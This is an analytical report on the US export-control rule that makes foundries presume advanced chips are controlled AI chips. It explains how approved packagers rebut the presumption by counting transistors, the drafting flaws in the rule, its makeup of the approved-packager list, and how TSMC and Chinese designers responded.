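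A Chinese company that designs a phone processor must rely on the packager to rebut the presumption. The company can be neither approved nor authorized, so its own datasheet has no effect, however accurate. Suppose the processor has 19 billion transistors, which is typical of a recent high-end phone chip. If the foundry or an approved packager packages it outside China, that firm can confirm that the count is below 30 billion and ship the chip to China without a 3A090.a licence. If the company keeps its usual Chinese packager, the presumption stands. BIS had approved no Chinese packagers, so CSIS advised Chinese designers to switch to approved packagers from other countries.

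A harmless design could also be blocked because it had too many transistors. If the company's next processor had 32 billion, neither the foundry nor the packager could clear it in 2025, even though it was for phones. The exporter would have to apply for a licence, which BIS would probably refuse.

A Malaysian start-up's AI chip is the most awkward of the four. The start-up cannot be an authorized designer, because Malaysia is in neither Group A:1 nor A:5. If its chip has 20 billion transistors, an approved packager can clear it. But a chip with 35 billion, most of them in memory circuits on the die, would fail the transistor count even if its TPP were only 1,500, below every threshold in 3A090, and BIS does not accept the start-up's own figures.

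The start-up can apply to become an approved designer. It must describe its owners, any links to governments or militaries, the chips it plans and their intended uses, and it must let US officials inspect its premises. A refusal creates no new licence requirement. Until the start-up is approved, the foundry has to treat the chip as 3A090.a and cannot use the manufacturing exception. From 31 January 2025, the rules required the foundry to have a licence to send the chips to Malaysia, though BIS was probably not enforcing that requirement after May 2025.

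### Does a successful rebuttal settle the classification?

The opposite error is also possible, because a chip can meet the 3A090.a thresholds with fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's A100 scaled down to a third of its size, for instance, would still meet them with only 18 billion. An approved packager could truthfully certify that such a chip is below the limit, which would rebut the presumption.

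BIS did not say directly what happens then. One argument for treating the chip as cleared is that Note 1 forbids foundries and packagers from relying on another party's statement to confirm a classification, except through the three routes. This implies that a statement made through one of them is enough. BIS also wrote that any of the three would let a customer proceed without applying for a licence.

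The wording of the routes suggests that overcoming the presumption does not by itself take a chip out of 3A090.a. BIS said only that a valid statement "overcomes the presumption", and it left the thresholds in 3A090.a unchanged. It also described the three routes as making the customer's own claims about performance more credible, which assumes that there is still a claim about performance and that it could be false.

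The second reading seems better. After a successful rebuttal, the chip's classification depends on its TPP and performance density, as it did before the rule. A foundry with a valid transistor statement and no red flags can reasonably ship. A foundry that has seen a datasheet putting the chip above the thresholds should not, even if the packager has signed a statement. The packager's statement doesn't help the designer when the designer later exports the chip, because the presumption never applied to the designer, whose exports were always classified by the chip's actual performance.

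The difference matters because BIS can generally impose civil penalties without proving that an exporter knew it was breaking the rules. A foundry that relied on an honest count would be safe under the first reading, but under the second it might still have shipped a controlled chip without a licence, though it would have a good argument for leniency.

### Drafting faults and the February 2025 correction

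The worst mistake in Note 1 is in its last paragraph, paragraph d, which restates when the presumption applies. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that a foundry must presume a chip is controlled if the package will have a transistor count "exceeding" the limit, or if no eligible company can confirm the count, but in the regulation itself it wrote "below 30 billion transistors". Read literally, paragraph d applies the presumption to small chips, and to large ones only if nobody can confirm their count. A phone processor with 19 billion transistors would be presumed controlled again under paragraph d after being cleared under paragraph c.

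The rest of the note makes the intended meaning clear, and the law firms that summarised the rule treated a low count as clearing a chip, but the regulation is the binding text. A second flaw is that paragraph d mentions performance statements only from approved designers, although paragraph a also accepts them from authorized designers.

Other slips are less serious. Note 1 cites the wrong part of the regulations for the list of approved designers. The foundry's first report covers sales from 15 January 2025 according to the regulation, but from 31 January according to the explanation. Later reports are due 30 days after the quarter ends under the regulation, while the explanation gives fixed dates that do not always match. For the quarter ending on 31 January, the deadline is 2 March in most years under the regulation, but 28 February in the explanation. BIS also set higher transistor limits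 for packages without HBM in 2027 and from 2029 onwards, but gave none for 2028.

Even specialists had trouble interpreting the rule. A package meets BIS's transistor test if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or if it has no HBM and is below the higher limit for that year. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises many technology companies, told clients that a package always had to be below a yearly limit, and also had to have either fewer than 30 billion transistors or no HBM. On that reading, nobody could have used the foundry or packager route in 2025, because the first yearly limit was for 2027.

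The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a correction in February 2025, but for a different error. The licence table for 3A090 had applied the worldwide requirement to the entire entry "except 3A090.a". This was the reverse of what BIS intended, because it exempted the most powerful AI chips and covered the less powerful ones and high-bandwidth memory. BIS changed the line so that the worldwide requirement applied to 3A090.a, and explained the different starting dates for presumed chips and other chips. It also reprinted the whole entry, with the word "below" still in paragraph d. When BIS amended Note 1 again in April 2026, it changed only the deadline for authorized designers.

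## How a packager counts the transistors in a finished chip

The figure a packager must attest to, which BIS calls the "aggregated approximated transistor count", takes only multiplication and addition:

Count for one die = transistor density of its manufacturing process × area of the die

Count for the package = sum of the counts for all the advanced logic dies inside

Transistor density is the number of transistors a manufacturing process can fit into one square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million, for example, so a 100-square-millimetre die counts as 9.1 billion transistors. A package with two such dies counts as 18.2 billion.

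The packager counts only the transistors on dies of the kind the presumption covers. This excludes controller dies from older production lines and the memory layers of an HBM stack. The bottom layer of the stack is harder to classify because it is a logic die that connects the memory to the processor, and memory makers have begun to order it from advanced foundry lines. BIS describes such a die as a "logic integrated circuit" in the control-list entry for HBM, so a careful packager would include it.

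### The density estimate and the design-file count

The Bureau of Industry and Security allows two methods of counting the transistors on a die. The first is the multiplication above. It usually overestimates the number, because real chips also need room for wiring, contacts and other circuits that do not pack tightly. For Nvidia's A100 it gives 75 billion transistors, but the chip has 54 billion. The gap is much wider for the 7-nanometre processor in Microsoft's Xbox Series X games console, which measures about 360 square millimetres. The estimate is 33 billion, more than twice the 15.3 billion that Microsoft reports.

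BIS acknowledged that the estimate may be "significantly higher than the true transistor count", but considered this safe. If the estimate is below the limit, the packager can be confident that the true count is too.

Multiplying a die's area by its transistor density gives an upper limit on the transistor count only if the density is a true maximum. BIS defines density as the number of transistors that "can be fabricated" per square millimetre, but it published no list of densities and did not specify the type of circuit. Analysts usually quote figures for a mixture of common logic circuits, and memory circuits on the same die can be denser. Groq, an American chip designer, put a lot of memory on its first AI processor, a 14-nanometre die of 725 square millimetres. The usual density for that process, about 33 million transistors per square millimetre, gives an estimate of 24 billion transistors,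 but Groq's own figure is 26.8 billion.

Analysts also disagree about the densities, with estimates for TSMC's 5-nanometre process ranging from about 138 million to more than 170 million transistors per square millimetre. A die of 200 square millimetres would have 27.6 billion transistors at the lower figure and more than 34 billion at the higher one, so the choice of estimate could decide whether the die passes.

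The second method, which BIS intended for borderline cases, uses the designer's GDS file. A transistor appears wherever a shape on the gate layer crosses a strip of active silicon (gates turn transistors on and off). Standard design software can find and count these crossings. The Xbox processor would exceed a limit of 30 billion transistors under the first method but fall well below it under the second.

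Even this count involves some judgement. Designers often draw one large transistor as several smaller ones side by side, and the software can count them as one or as many. Designers also add "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but keep the chip's surface flat during manufacturing. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exclude these, saying that the rule gave no guidance on them. But BIS told companies to count "both active and passive" transistors, which suggests that dummies are included.

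### What the packager can check for itself

The packager has direct knowledge of only some of the inputs:

| Input | Who normally has it | Can the packager check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dies in the package | Packager | Yes, it mounts them |
| Whether there is HBM | Packager | Yes, it mounts the stacks |
| Area of each die | Designer, foundry and packager | Yes, by measuring |
| Manufacturing process | Designer and foundry | Not without laboratory analysis |
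| Transistor density | Foundry | Only roughly, against published estimates |
| Design file | Designer and foundry | Only the die's outline and contacts |

A packager knows the area of the dies because it needs their size to cut up a wafer. The process used to make them is harder to determine. A laboratory such as TechInsights can slice through a die and examine its transistors under an electron microscope, but a packager is unlikely to do this for an ordinary order, so it has to ask the foundry. A wrong answer would change the count a great deal, since a die of 300 square millimetres counts as 27 billion transistors at 7 nanometres but 41 billion at 5 nanometres.

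The foundry is a fairly reliable source for this, since it chose the production line and has its own legal duties under the rule. If the dies come from several foundries, the packager needs the information from each.

The second method requires the design file. If a customer gives the packager a copy, the packager can check that the outline and contacts match the die, but it cannot easily tell whether the circuits match, so a dishonest customer could send a file with fewer transistors. The foundry made its masks from the real file, so it is better placed to run the software, if its contract allows it. In borderline cases, the packager's statement may therefore depend on the foundry's count.

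A company that only tests chips is worse placed still. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that it cannot verify the count at all.

### The limits for 2026 to 2029

The basic limit of 30 billion applies with or without HBM, and the later increases only without it:

| Date of export | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
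| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Unclear: below 30 or 35 billion |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

BIS did not explain the increases, but it probably made them because ordinary processors gain transistors with every generation. Apple's M4, a tablet and laptop chip from 2024, already has 28 billion.

For packages without HBM, BIS set a limit of 35 billion transistors for exports "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter". Read literally, this means the limit falls back to the basic 30 billion in 2028. BIS can hardly have wanted a one-year drop, and it probably meant the 35 billion limit to last for two years. But that reading contradicts the literal text, and BIS did not fill the gap when it corrected the entry in February 2025.

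The transistor limit that applies depends on the shipment date. Suppose a foundry sends wafers to a packager in December 2027 for a product with 33 billion transistors and no HBM. The foundry can rely on the higher limit, but if the packager ships the finished chips in January 2028, it may not be able to, even though the product is the same. Unless BIS clarifies the text, a cautious packager would use the 30 billion limit throughout 2028.

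### How large a die can be

The next table converts the limits into die areas, using commonly cited transistor densities for TSMC's processes. The densities are outside estimates, and TSMC's own figures may differ.

| Process | Transistors per mm² | Area at 30 billion | Area at 35 billion | Area at 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 million | 1,034 mm² | 1,207 mm² | 1,379 mm² |
| 7 nm | 91 million | 330 mm² | 385 mm² | 440 mm² |
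| 5 nm | 138 million | 217 mm² | 254 mm² | 290 mm² |
| 3 nm | 216 million | 139 mm² | 162 mm² | 185 mm² |

At 16 nanometres, a single die cannot normally reach even the lowest limit. The machines that project the circuit pattern onto the wafer expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, or 858 square millimetres. A die that fills this area has about 25 billion transistors by the density estimate. Some foundries' processes in this class are denser, which narrows the margin. Intel gave a figure of 37.5 million transistors per square millimetre for its 14-nanometre process, which would put 32 billion in the same area.

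A designer can also join many exposures into one very large chip. The Wafer Scale Engine 2, from the American company Cerebras, joins 84 exposed fields and has 2.6 trillion transistors, according to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopaedia.

Dies that would each pass on their own can exceed the transistor limit when packaged together. A 7-nanometre die of 250 square millimetres counts as 22.8 billion transistors, well below the limit. Two of them in one package count as 45.5 billion, which exceeds every limit up to and including the one for 2029.

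The Chinese company Xiaomi launched the XRING O1, a 3-nanometre phone processor, in 2025. The chip measures 109 square millimetres, so the density estimate is 23.5 billion transistors, but Xiaomi says it has 19 billion. In 2025, a packager could clear the chip without seeing the design file. But *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported that BIS stopped accepting transistor counts for chips from Chinese designers in November 2026.

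Huawei's Ascend 910 is closer to the limit than one might expect of an AI accelerator. In 2019, Huawei said the original version's compute die measured 456 square millimetres and was made with a 7-nanometre process. The density estimate for that die is 41.5 billion transistors, well above the limit. But if Huawei filled the die only as densely as Nvidia filled the A100, which has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre, it has just under 30 billion, and the die on its own might pass if its transistors were counted from the design file.

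The packager also has to count the transistors in the package's 168-square-millimetre input-output die. If Huawei made this die on a 16-nanometre process, it could add as many as 4.9 billion transistors, bringing the total to almost 35 billion. The package would then fail because of a die that does none of the AI calculations. Each of the two compute dies in the later 910C would have to be smaller than 165 square millimetres for the package to pass on the density estimate.

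### Harmless chips that fail

A large share of the transistors in an AI accelerator form multiply-accumulate units, whereas most of those in a general-purpose processor store data, predict which instruction comes next or handle graphics and video.

The largest consumer chips have nearly as many transistors as the largest accelerators. Surf Wiki lists 184 billion for Apple's M3 Ultra, a desktop processor made of two 3-nanometre dies, and 208 billion for Nvidia's B100 accelerator. The B100's TPP is about 28,000, while outside estimates of the M3 Ultra's speed imply a TPP of around 1,500, which is below every threshold in 3A090. The M3 Ultra has only about 12% fewer transistors than the B100, but the B100 has almost twenty times the computing power that the controls are meant to restrict.

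Unlike Apple, Chinese designers cannot rely on their datasheets. Alibaba's Yitian 710, a server processor announced in 2021, has 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. It is a general-purpose chip without a large block of multiply-accumulate units, so its TPP is probably a few hundred. The January 2025 rule would still have treated it as a 3A090.a chip.

### Controlled chips that pass

Some advanced AI chips, including well-known accelerators, fall below the limit, although BIS considers a package below it very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip.

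Groq's processor is the clearest example of a controlled chip that a transistor count would miss. Groq rates it at 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 750 × 8 = 6,000. That is 25% above the 4,800 threshold, so the chip falls under 3A090.a. Yet it has only 26.8 billion transistors and would pass by either method. Because it is a single 14-nanometre die, it was very unlikely to fail the density estimate, which suggests the count is less reliable at the older end of the "advanced" range.

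Google's TPU v4, an accelerator that Google has used to train large language models, passes too. By Google's figures, it has 22 billion transistors and performs 275 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 4,400. Google gives the die area only as less than 600 square millimetres, so the performance density is more than 7.3, well above the 5.92 at which 3A090.a applies to a chip with this TPP. The TPU v4 also has HBM. It would probably fail on the transistor-density estimate, which is more than 50 billion transistors for a 7-nanometre die of nearly 600 square millimetres. A packager would have to use the design file to clear it, which BIS allows.

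Nvidia's L4, a small accelerator for running AI models in data centres, shows what the later limits will do. It performs 242 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, leaving aside the higher rate for sparse data:

TPP = 242 × 8 = 1,936

Performance density = 1,936 ÷ 294.5 mm² = 6.57

The L4 is therefore a 3A090.a chip. It has 35.8 billion transistors and no HBM, which puts it over the current limit and 0.8 billion over the 2027 limit. In 2029 it will pass by the design-file count but not by the density estimate for its 5-nanometre-class process, which is 40.6 billion, just over that year's limit.

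The count would not help Google, Groq or Nvidia avoid a licence, since their own figures show that the chips are controlled. The danger is that an honest packager would pass a similar chip that came from an unknown company with a false datasheet.

The most efficient designs show how much computing power a chip could have and still pass the transistor check. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800. A chip with the same ratio of TPP to transistors and just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900. If the packager used only the density estimate, the die would have to stay below 217 square millimetres, and the TPP would be about 4,200. 3A090.a would cover either chip. These figures are rough because some parts of a chip do not shrink in proportion, but TPU v4 and Groq's processor have similar ratios of computing power to transistors.

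### Is transistor count a good proxy?

A transistor count is a poor test of whether a chip is in 3A090.a, since it produces large errors in both directions. It works better as a cap on the computing power of any one package. To match one B100, a buyer would need about five chips with a TPP of 5,900, along with more memory, circuit boards and network equipment to connect them. The smaller chips would also lose time exchanging data with one another.

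The cap applies to each package separately, so a determined buyer can order more packages. One account describes the November 2026 change as an attempt to stop Chinese-backed companies in Southeast Asia from doing something similar by splitting up designs so that each chip stayed below the limit. An honest packager would not detect this tactic by counting transistors, because every package would be below the limit.

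A designer has less to gain from padding a chip with memory, because memory lowers the performance density but raises the transistor count. The Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to include on-chip memory when they measure the area of a logic die, so a designer whose chip has a performance density slightly above 5.92 might add memory to lower it. But the usual memory cell has six transistors per bit, so 100 megabytes adds about 5 billion transistors.

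No single limit, even a lower one, can separate harmless chips from controlled ones, because their transistor counts overlap. To exclude TPU v4, BIS would have to set the limit at 22 billion or less, which would put Xiaomi's phone chip at most 3 billion below it. A limit low enough to exclude an A100 scaled down to a third of its size, with 18 billion transistors, would also block the phone chip.

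A lower limit for packages with HBM would be more precise. Phone and laptop processors do not use HBM, and the packager can see whether a package contains it. BIS also distinguishes between packages with and without HBM, but only by raising the limit for those without it, starting in 2027, so an accelerator like TPU v4 can still pass. A limit of 15 billion transistors for packages with HBM would catch TPU v4 without affecting any phone. Groq's processor would still pass because it keeps its data in memory on the die and has no HBM.

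## Which packaging firms were approved, and on what terms

BIS put 24 companies on its first list of approved packagers, which is supplement no. 7 to part 740 of the EAR. Only half are packagers in the usual sense. The others test chips, make or design their own, or, in Fabrinet's case, build optical equipment for other companies.

| Main business | Companies |
|---|---|
| Large packagers | Amkor, ASE, Powertech |
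| Smaller or specialised packagers | HT Micron, LB Semicon, Nepes, QP Technologies, Raytek, SFA Semicon, Shinko, Sigurd, Steco |
| Chip testing | Ardentec, Doosan Tesna, Giga Solution, KESM, Micro Silicon Electronics |
| Foundries and chip companies that also package | GlobalFoundries, IBM, Intel, Samsung, TSMC, UMC |
| Optical equipment | Fabrinet |

Nine of the companies are Taiwanese, six Korean and five American. The other four are Shinko in Japan, KESM in Malaysia, HT Micron in Brazil and Fabrinet, which does most of its manufacturing in Thailand. In November 2026, BIS added licence requirements for controlled chips going to Malaysia, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster. Three of the companies BIS had vetted therefore worked mainly in countries it later singled out as risky.

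Approval is of little use to a company that only tests chips, because a transistor count is valid under Note 1 only if it comes from the approved company that packages the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to stop admitting companies that only test. It pointed out that BIS defines an OSAT as a company that assembles, packages and tests chips, but lets companies apply if they have done only one of these.

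The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in its explanation of the rule that "processing by an approved 'OSAT' company" overcomes the presumption, without mentioning packaging or a transistor count. Note 1 contains no such route, so a careful exporter would ignore that sentence. Taken literally, it would let testing by KESM alone clear any chip, however many transistors it had.

The list had the same 24 names in an official copy of *Part 740* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dated 7 December 2025. BIS did not change the list in April 2026, when it extended the deadline for chip designers. It expected the extension to lead to 20 more approved designers but made no forecast for packagers. Packagers have less reason to hurry because they have no temporary status about to expire.

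### How BIS chose the first 24

None of the 24 approved firms could have applied through the formal procedure, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in the same rule that approved them. BIS started with packagers that were already working on advanced logic chips and were headquartered outside Macau and the D:5 countries. It then vetted them with the other export control agencies, using public sources and the government's own information.

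The agencies judged packagers by the same criteria as chip designers, including whether a company had a long history of buying advanced chips and whether it could prevent misuse of computing resources. Those two criteria suit a data centre operator better than a packager, which normally works on its customers' chips. BIS published no criterion for the job it was giving packagers, such as whether a company can trace every wafer from delivery to shipment or find out which process the foundry used.

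Some of the names are also surprising. Steco packages chips that control displays, which foundries usually make on older production lines, and HT Micron mainly packages memory. Fabrinet is a better fit than it may seem, because its optical modules contain processors from advanced nodes. King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese company that tests Nvidia's AI chips, is not on the list. Its absence probably matters little to the company, since it can rely on Nvidia's datasheets and could not use the packager route anyway.

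### How a newcomer applies

To join the list under section 748.16 of the EAR, a packager must email the Bureau of Industry and Security a request for an advisory opinion, which is normally a written answer to a question about the rules. The packager must already have assembled, tested or packaged chips, or have credible plans to do so.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748* sets out what the request must contain. The company must disclose:

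- every name it trades under and the address of every site;
- its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures;
- any business or corporate ties to governments or militaries;
- the advanced logic chips it expects to handle, with their classification, performance and intended uses; and
- how it will keep the required records.

Someone with authority to bind the company must certify that it will comply with section 748.16. The company must also acknowledge that diverting the chips is illegal and agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

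The list of chips may be the hardest part to complete. A packager does not usually know how fast its customers' chips calculate, so it has to ask the designers, even though its own count is meant to replace claims like theirs.

The End-User Review Committee decides whether to approve the company. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-User Review Committee (ERC)*, the Commerce Department chairs the committee, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State also vote, and the Treasury gives advice when needed. The committee considers the company's record, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and its home country's export controls. The committee may decide that officials should visit the company before the vote.

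The Bureau of Industry and Security handles these requests under its procedure for validated end-users, which are foreign companies that can receive certain controlled goods without individual licences. The procedure, set out in *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, requires a unanimous vote by the departments involved to approve a company, but only a majority vote to remove one. A company that is refused can apply again.

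### Changes, suspension and removal

A company on the list must ask BIS to modify its entry if its name changes or someone else takes control of it. The committee considers a change of ownership under all the criteria it applies to new applicants. If a company ceases to exist or can no longer follow the rules for approved companies, it must ask BIS to remove it from the list.

The rule covers changes like the sale of Shinko. In 2025, a few months after Shinko joined the list, Fujitsu sold its controlling stake in the company to a group led by Japan Investment Corporation, a state-backed fund. Shinko was still on the list in December. The list gives only company names, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether BIS reviewed the sale.

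The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revise, suspend or revoke an approval, entirely or in part. BIS did not specify the grounds in section 748.16 or promise the company notice. It also said that any member of the committee can propose a removal.

A packager that suddenly lost its approval could be left holding its customers' unfinished chips. It could no longer use transistor counts to show that the chips fell outside 3A090.a. Unless the designer was approved or authorized, the packager would have to treat them as covered and might need a licence even to send them back. Section 748.16 provides no grace period for such chips.

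### What the first 24 did not have to sign

Applicants give their undertakings as part of the request, so the first 24 companies apparently never had to give them. BIS promised "supplemental outreach" to these companies to make sure they kept complying with the rules, but did not say they would have to sign anything.

This matters most for inspections. If US officials want to inspect a plant owned by a company that applied, they can cite its written agreement. ASE and Amkor may well let inspectors in, but the rule did not require such an agreement for their approval.

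The reporting duties also differ. An applicant must promptly tell the committee about any substantive change to what it disclosed, including its ownership. The first 24 made no such disclosures in a request, so they have a clear duty to report only if their name, control or legal status changes, or if they can no longer comply. If a Chinese investor bought a quarter of a packager's shares, an applicant would have to report the purchase, but one of the first 24 could argue that control had not changed.

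Purchases like this are plausible. In 2015, the Chinese group Tsinghua Unigroup agreed to buy about 25% of Powertech and made a similar agreement with SPIL, a Taiwanese packager that now belongs to ASE. Both deals later fell through.

The missing undertakings may not matter much while relations with BIS are good. The general rules on record-keeping and false statements apply to the first 24 as well, and BIS can revoke their approval if they refuse to cooperate. A large packager would not want to lose its approval over an inspection. But BIS could easily have set a deadline for all 24 to sign the same statement as everyone else.

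### Chinese-owned packagers

As with chip designers, BIS will not approve a packager whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, because such a firm could be pressured to give false information. The rule excludes JCET and Tongfu, two of the world's largest packagers, including their plants outside China.

JCET is based in Jiangyin, China, and the state-owned group China Resources became its controlling shareholder in 2024. JCET has plants in Singapore and Korea, most of which came with its 2015 purchase of the Singaporean packager STATS ChipPAC. These plants cannot qualify because their ultimate parent is based in China, which is in Group D:5, even though Singapore and Korea are not.

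The effect on JCET's Korean business depends on whose chips it packages. If Qualcomm sends it a phone processor, Qualcomm's datasheet rebuts the presumption and JCET does not need to be an approved packager. If a Chinese company sends it a similar processor, nobody can vouch for the chip, even if it has only 19 billion transistors. The foundry would have to treat the wafers as 3A090.a items and would need a licence to send them to JCET in Korea, under the requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad that BIS confirmed in May 2026.

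In 2016, Tongfu bought 85% of AMD's packaging and test plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, forming joint ventures in which AMD kept 15%. AMD is an approved designer, but its minority stake does not make either plant eligible for the packagers' list.

The plants can still package most of AMD's ordinary processors. The largest version of the server processor that AMD launched in 2022 has about 90 billion transistors, three times the limit, so even an approved packager could not clear it by confirming its transistor count. But its TPP is far below the 3A090.a thresholds. TSMC can therefore rely on AMD's datasheet and send the wafers to Penang or Suzhou without a 3A090.a licence.

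AMD's most powerful AI accelerators, by contrast, do fall under 3A090.a. AMD's status as an approved designer would let an independent Malaysian packager use the manufacturing exception, at least under the January 2025 rule. The Penang plant cannot use it because its ultimate parent is Chinese, so AMD's supplier would need a licence to send the dies there.

The exclusion therefore hurts Chinese-owned packagers mainly on true AI chips and on chips whose designers BIS does not trust. Chinese designers in the second group had used Chinese packagers heavily, and TrendForce reported that some of their orders moved to ASE and Powertech.

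### The approved packagers' plants in China

BIS excluded JCET's plant in Korea because of its owner. But BIS did not apply the location condition it set for foundries to the approved packagers, several of which have plants in China.

Amkor packages and tests chips at a large factory in Shanghai. Its services there include flip-chip packaging, which mounts the die face down to shorten its connections and is common for phone processors. ASE used to have more plants in China, but in 2021 it agreed to sell four, in Shanghai, Suzhou, Kunshan and Weihai, to the Chinese investment firm Wise Road Capital. It kept its subsidiary SPIL's packaging and test plant in Suzhou. Another subsidiary, USI, has several factories in China that build chips into electronic modules. Intel, which is also on the packagers' list, has a packaging and test plant in Chengdu.

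A transistor count from Shanghai can be as accurate as one from Korea, since staff can count and measure the same dies in the same way. The greater risk is that the foundry has to send unpackaged dies or wafers to China. If some go missing, a Chinese company could put several dies into one package, as Huawei did with two in the Ascend 910C. US officials would also find it harder to investigate, because they need the cooperation of China's Ministry of Commerce to inspect a site there.

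BIS's argument about pressure also applies to these plants to some extent, because the managers in Shanghai are subject to Chinese law whoever owns the factory. However, an American or Taiwanese parent has a large business elsewhere to protect and can move work away from a plant it doesn't trust. JCET's controlling shareholder, by contrast, belongs to the Chinese state. Ownership is therefore a reasonable test of whether to believe a company, but it does little to protect dies already in China.

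#### Does approval cover a subsidiary in China?

BIS seems to have deliberately left a location condition out of the packager route. It set out the foundry and packager routes side by side, in almost identical words, but included the condition only for foundries. It explained that it considers foundries reliable partly because of where the packaging takes place, and packagers reliable because the US government has vetted them. On the wording alone, an approved packager can therefore work in China.

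It is unclear whether Amkor's Shanghai factory belongs to an approved company. The list names the American parent, "Amkor Technology, Inc.", but a separate Chinese subsidiary runs the factory. BIS did not say whether a parent's approval extends to its subsidiaries, and the list contains evidence for both answers.

ASE's entry suggests that approval covers a company's subsidiaries. The listed company, ASE Technology Holding, owns the group's packaging businesses but does not package chips itself. If its approval did not cover subsidiaries, BIS would have approved the parent of the world's largest packager without approving any of the group's packaging. Samsung's entry suggests the opposite, because the list also includes Steco, in which Samsung Electronics has a majority stake. Steco would not need its own entry if Samsung's approval covered it.

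BIS may have collected the names without settling the question. ASE's entry seems the better guide, because an unnecessary entry for Steco does no harm, whereas the opposite reading would make ASE's approval almost useless. But this inference rests on a list of names, and a packager that relied on it could be wrong.

Whether a parent's approval covers its subsidiaries is especially important for those in China, because they probably could not get approval separately. Section 748.16 excludes any company headquartered in a D:5 country, even if its ultimate parent is American. Amkor's Shanghai subsidiary therefore either shares its parent's approval or has no obvious way to get approved.

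In March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to confirm that a company's approval covers all its subsidiaries. Failing that, it wanted BIS to accept the parent's statement for a packaging site in a D:5 country. It argued that an American parent is ultimately responsible for its subsidiaries' compliance, and that foreign packagers would otherwise take over the work. The request suggests that companies were unsure whether approval covered subsidiaries and had business in China that depended on the answer.

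BIS did not address the question in its April 2026 amendment or in its follow-up guidance that June. A packager could ask for an advisory opinion about its own plants, but other companies could not safely assume the same answer applied to them.

#### Foundries on the packagers' list

The missing condition also weakens the rule for foundries. TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries and UMC are all on the packagers' list, and few other foundries outside China can make chips at the 16/14-nanometre node or below. If one of these five packaged its own dies in China, it could not use the foundry route, but it could try the packager route because it is also an approved packager.

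Note 1 does not prevent a company from being both a foundry and an approved packager. BIS could still reasonably reply that a foundry packaging its own dies must use the route written for foundries. Otherwise the location condition would apply to hardly anyone outside China except newcomers such as Rapidus, a Japanese company setting up 2-nanometre production.

The foundry route has the opposite gap, because it sets a condition on location but not on ownership. A Chinese foundry that packaged its chips in Malaysia would meet the wording, although a Chinese-owned packager there would not. This has mattered little in practice so far, since SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its advanced chips in China and is on the Entity List.

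BIS could exclude plants in China without removing any company from the list. Its entries for validated end-users name the sites that may receive controlled goods, and its entries for packagers could likewise name the approved plants. BIS could also use its power to revoke an approval "in part" to drop a company's Chinese plants while still accepting counts from its plants elsewhere.

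## February 2025 to October 2026: How foundries, packagers and chip designers responded

The rule affected Chinese chip designers first, because BIS would not accept their own figures. About a week after foundries and packagers had to start complying, the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei reported that TSMC had written to many of these designers to say it would stop shipping their chips at 16/14 nanometres or below unless an approved packager handled them.

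### TSMC asks for a certificate

TSMC's shipment halt took effect on 31 January 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts 14/16nm Chip Shipments to Chinese IC Firms* (2025). Wang's *TSMC tightens restrictions on Chinese IC firms* adds that TSMC required a copy of the packager's official certification before releasing an order.

The evidence for this is decent but narrow. ijiwei said executives at several Chinese design companies had confirmed the notices. But Wang, TrendForce and TechNode's *New US sanctions halt TSMC shipments* (2025) all relied on ijiwei, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC bans more chip sales to China* cited the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. None of them named a designer or estimated how many chips TSMC was holding back. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC said only that it might need a licence to ship products at 16 nanometres or below anywhere in the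 world "unless specific conditions are met", and that this could delay or prevent some shipments.

The reported demand is consistent with Note 1, but moving packaging to an approved firm such as ASE would not have helped a Chinese designer whose server processor had 60 billion transistors, twice the limit.

An unnamed source told ijiwei that some designers had to outsource certain sensitive orders completely, from tape-out (handing the finished design to the foundry) to final test, and could not intervene along the way. The rule did not require this. Such a condition would make it much harder for a designer to get a low transistor count from an approved packager and then send later wafers somewhere else. But the claim comes from that one source, and it is unclear who imposed the condition.

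According to Wang, designers that already used an approved packager could expect little disruption, while the others faced severe delays. BIS had published the rule only 15 days before the compliance date. Amkor notes in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US investors, that customers usually put a packager through a qualification process that may take several months. A designer that had relied on a Chinese packager could hardly have switched in time, even if ASE or Amkor had free capacity.

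### Where the orders went

By mid-February, ASE and Powertech had seen a surge in demand from Chinese designers, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Whitelist Shake-up Spurs China's Order Shift, Boosts Taiwan's OSATs* (2025), which relayed a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times and gave no figures. Given how long qualification takes, the surge was probably mostly enquiries and new bookings.

In *Taiwan OSAT firms set to benefit from TSMC's enforcement of BIS whitelist*, Wang and Li named Ardentec as one of the approved companies. But Ardentec mainly tests chips, so being on the list would not by itself have brought it any of this business.

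Some Chinese designers may have considered moving from TSMC to SMIC. DIGITIMES's *Chinese IC firms may shift 14nm orders to SMIC* raised the possibility in February 2025, but there is no public evidence of how many did. The transistor limit gave them little reason to move, since a single 14-nanometre die would normally have passed at an approved packager. Some might still have preferred SMIC because they could keep their Chinese packagers and worry less about the next US rule. Moving would have required a redesign, because a chip laid out for TSMC's process cannot simply be made on SMIC's.

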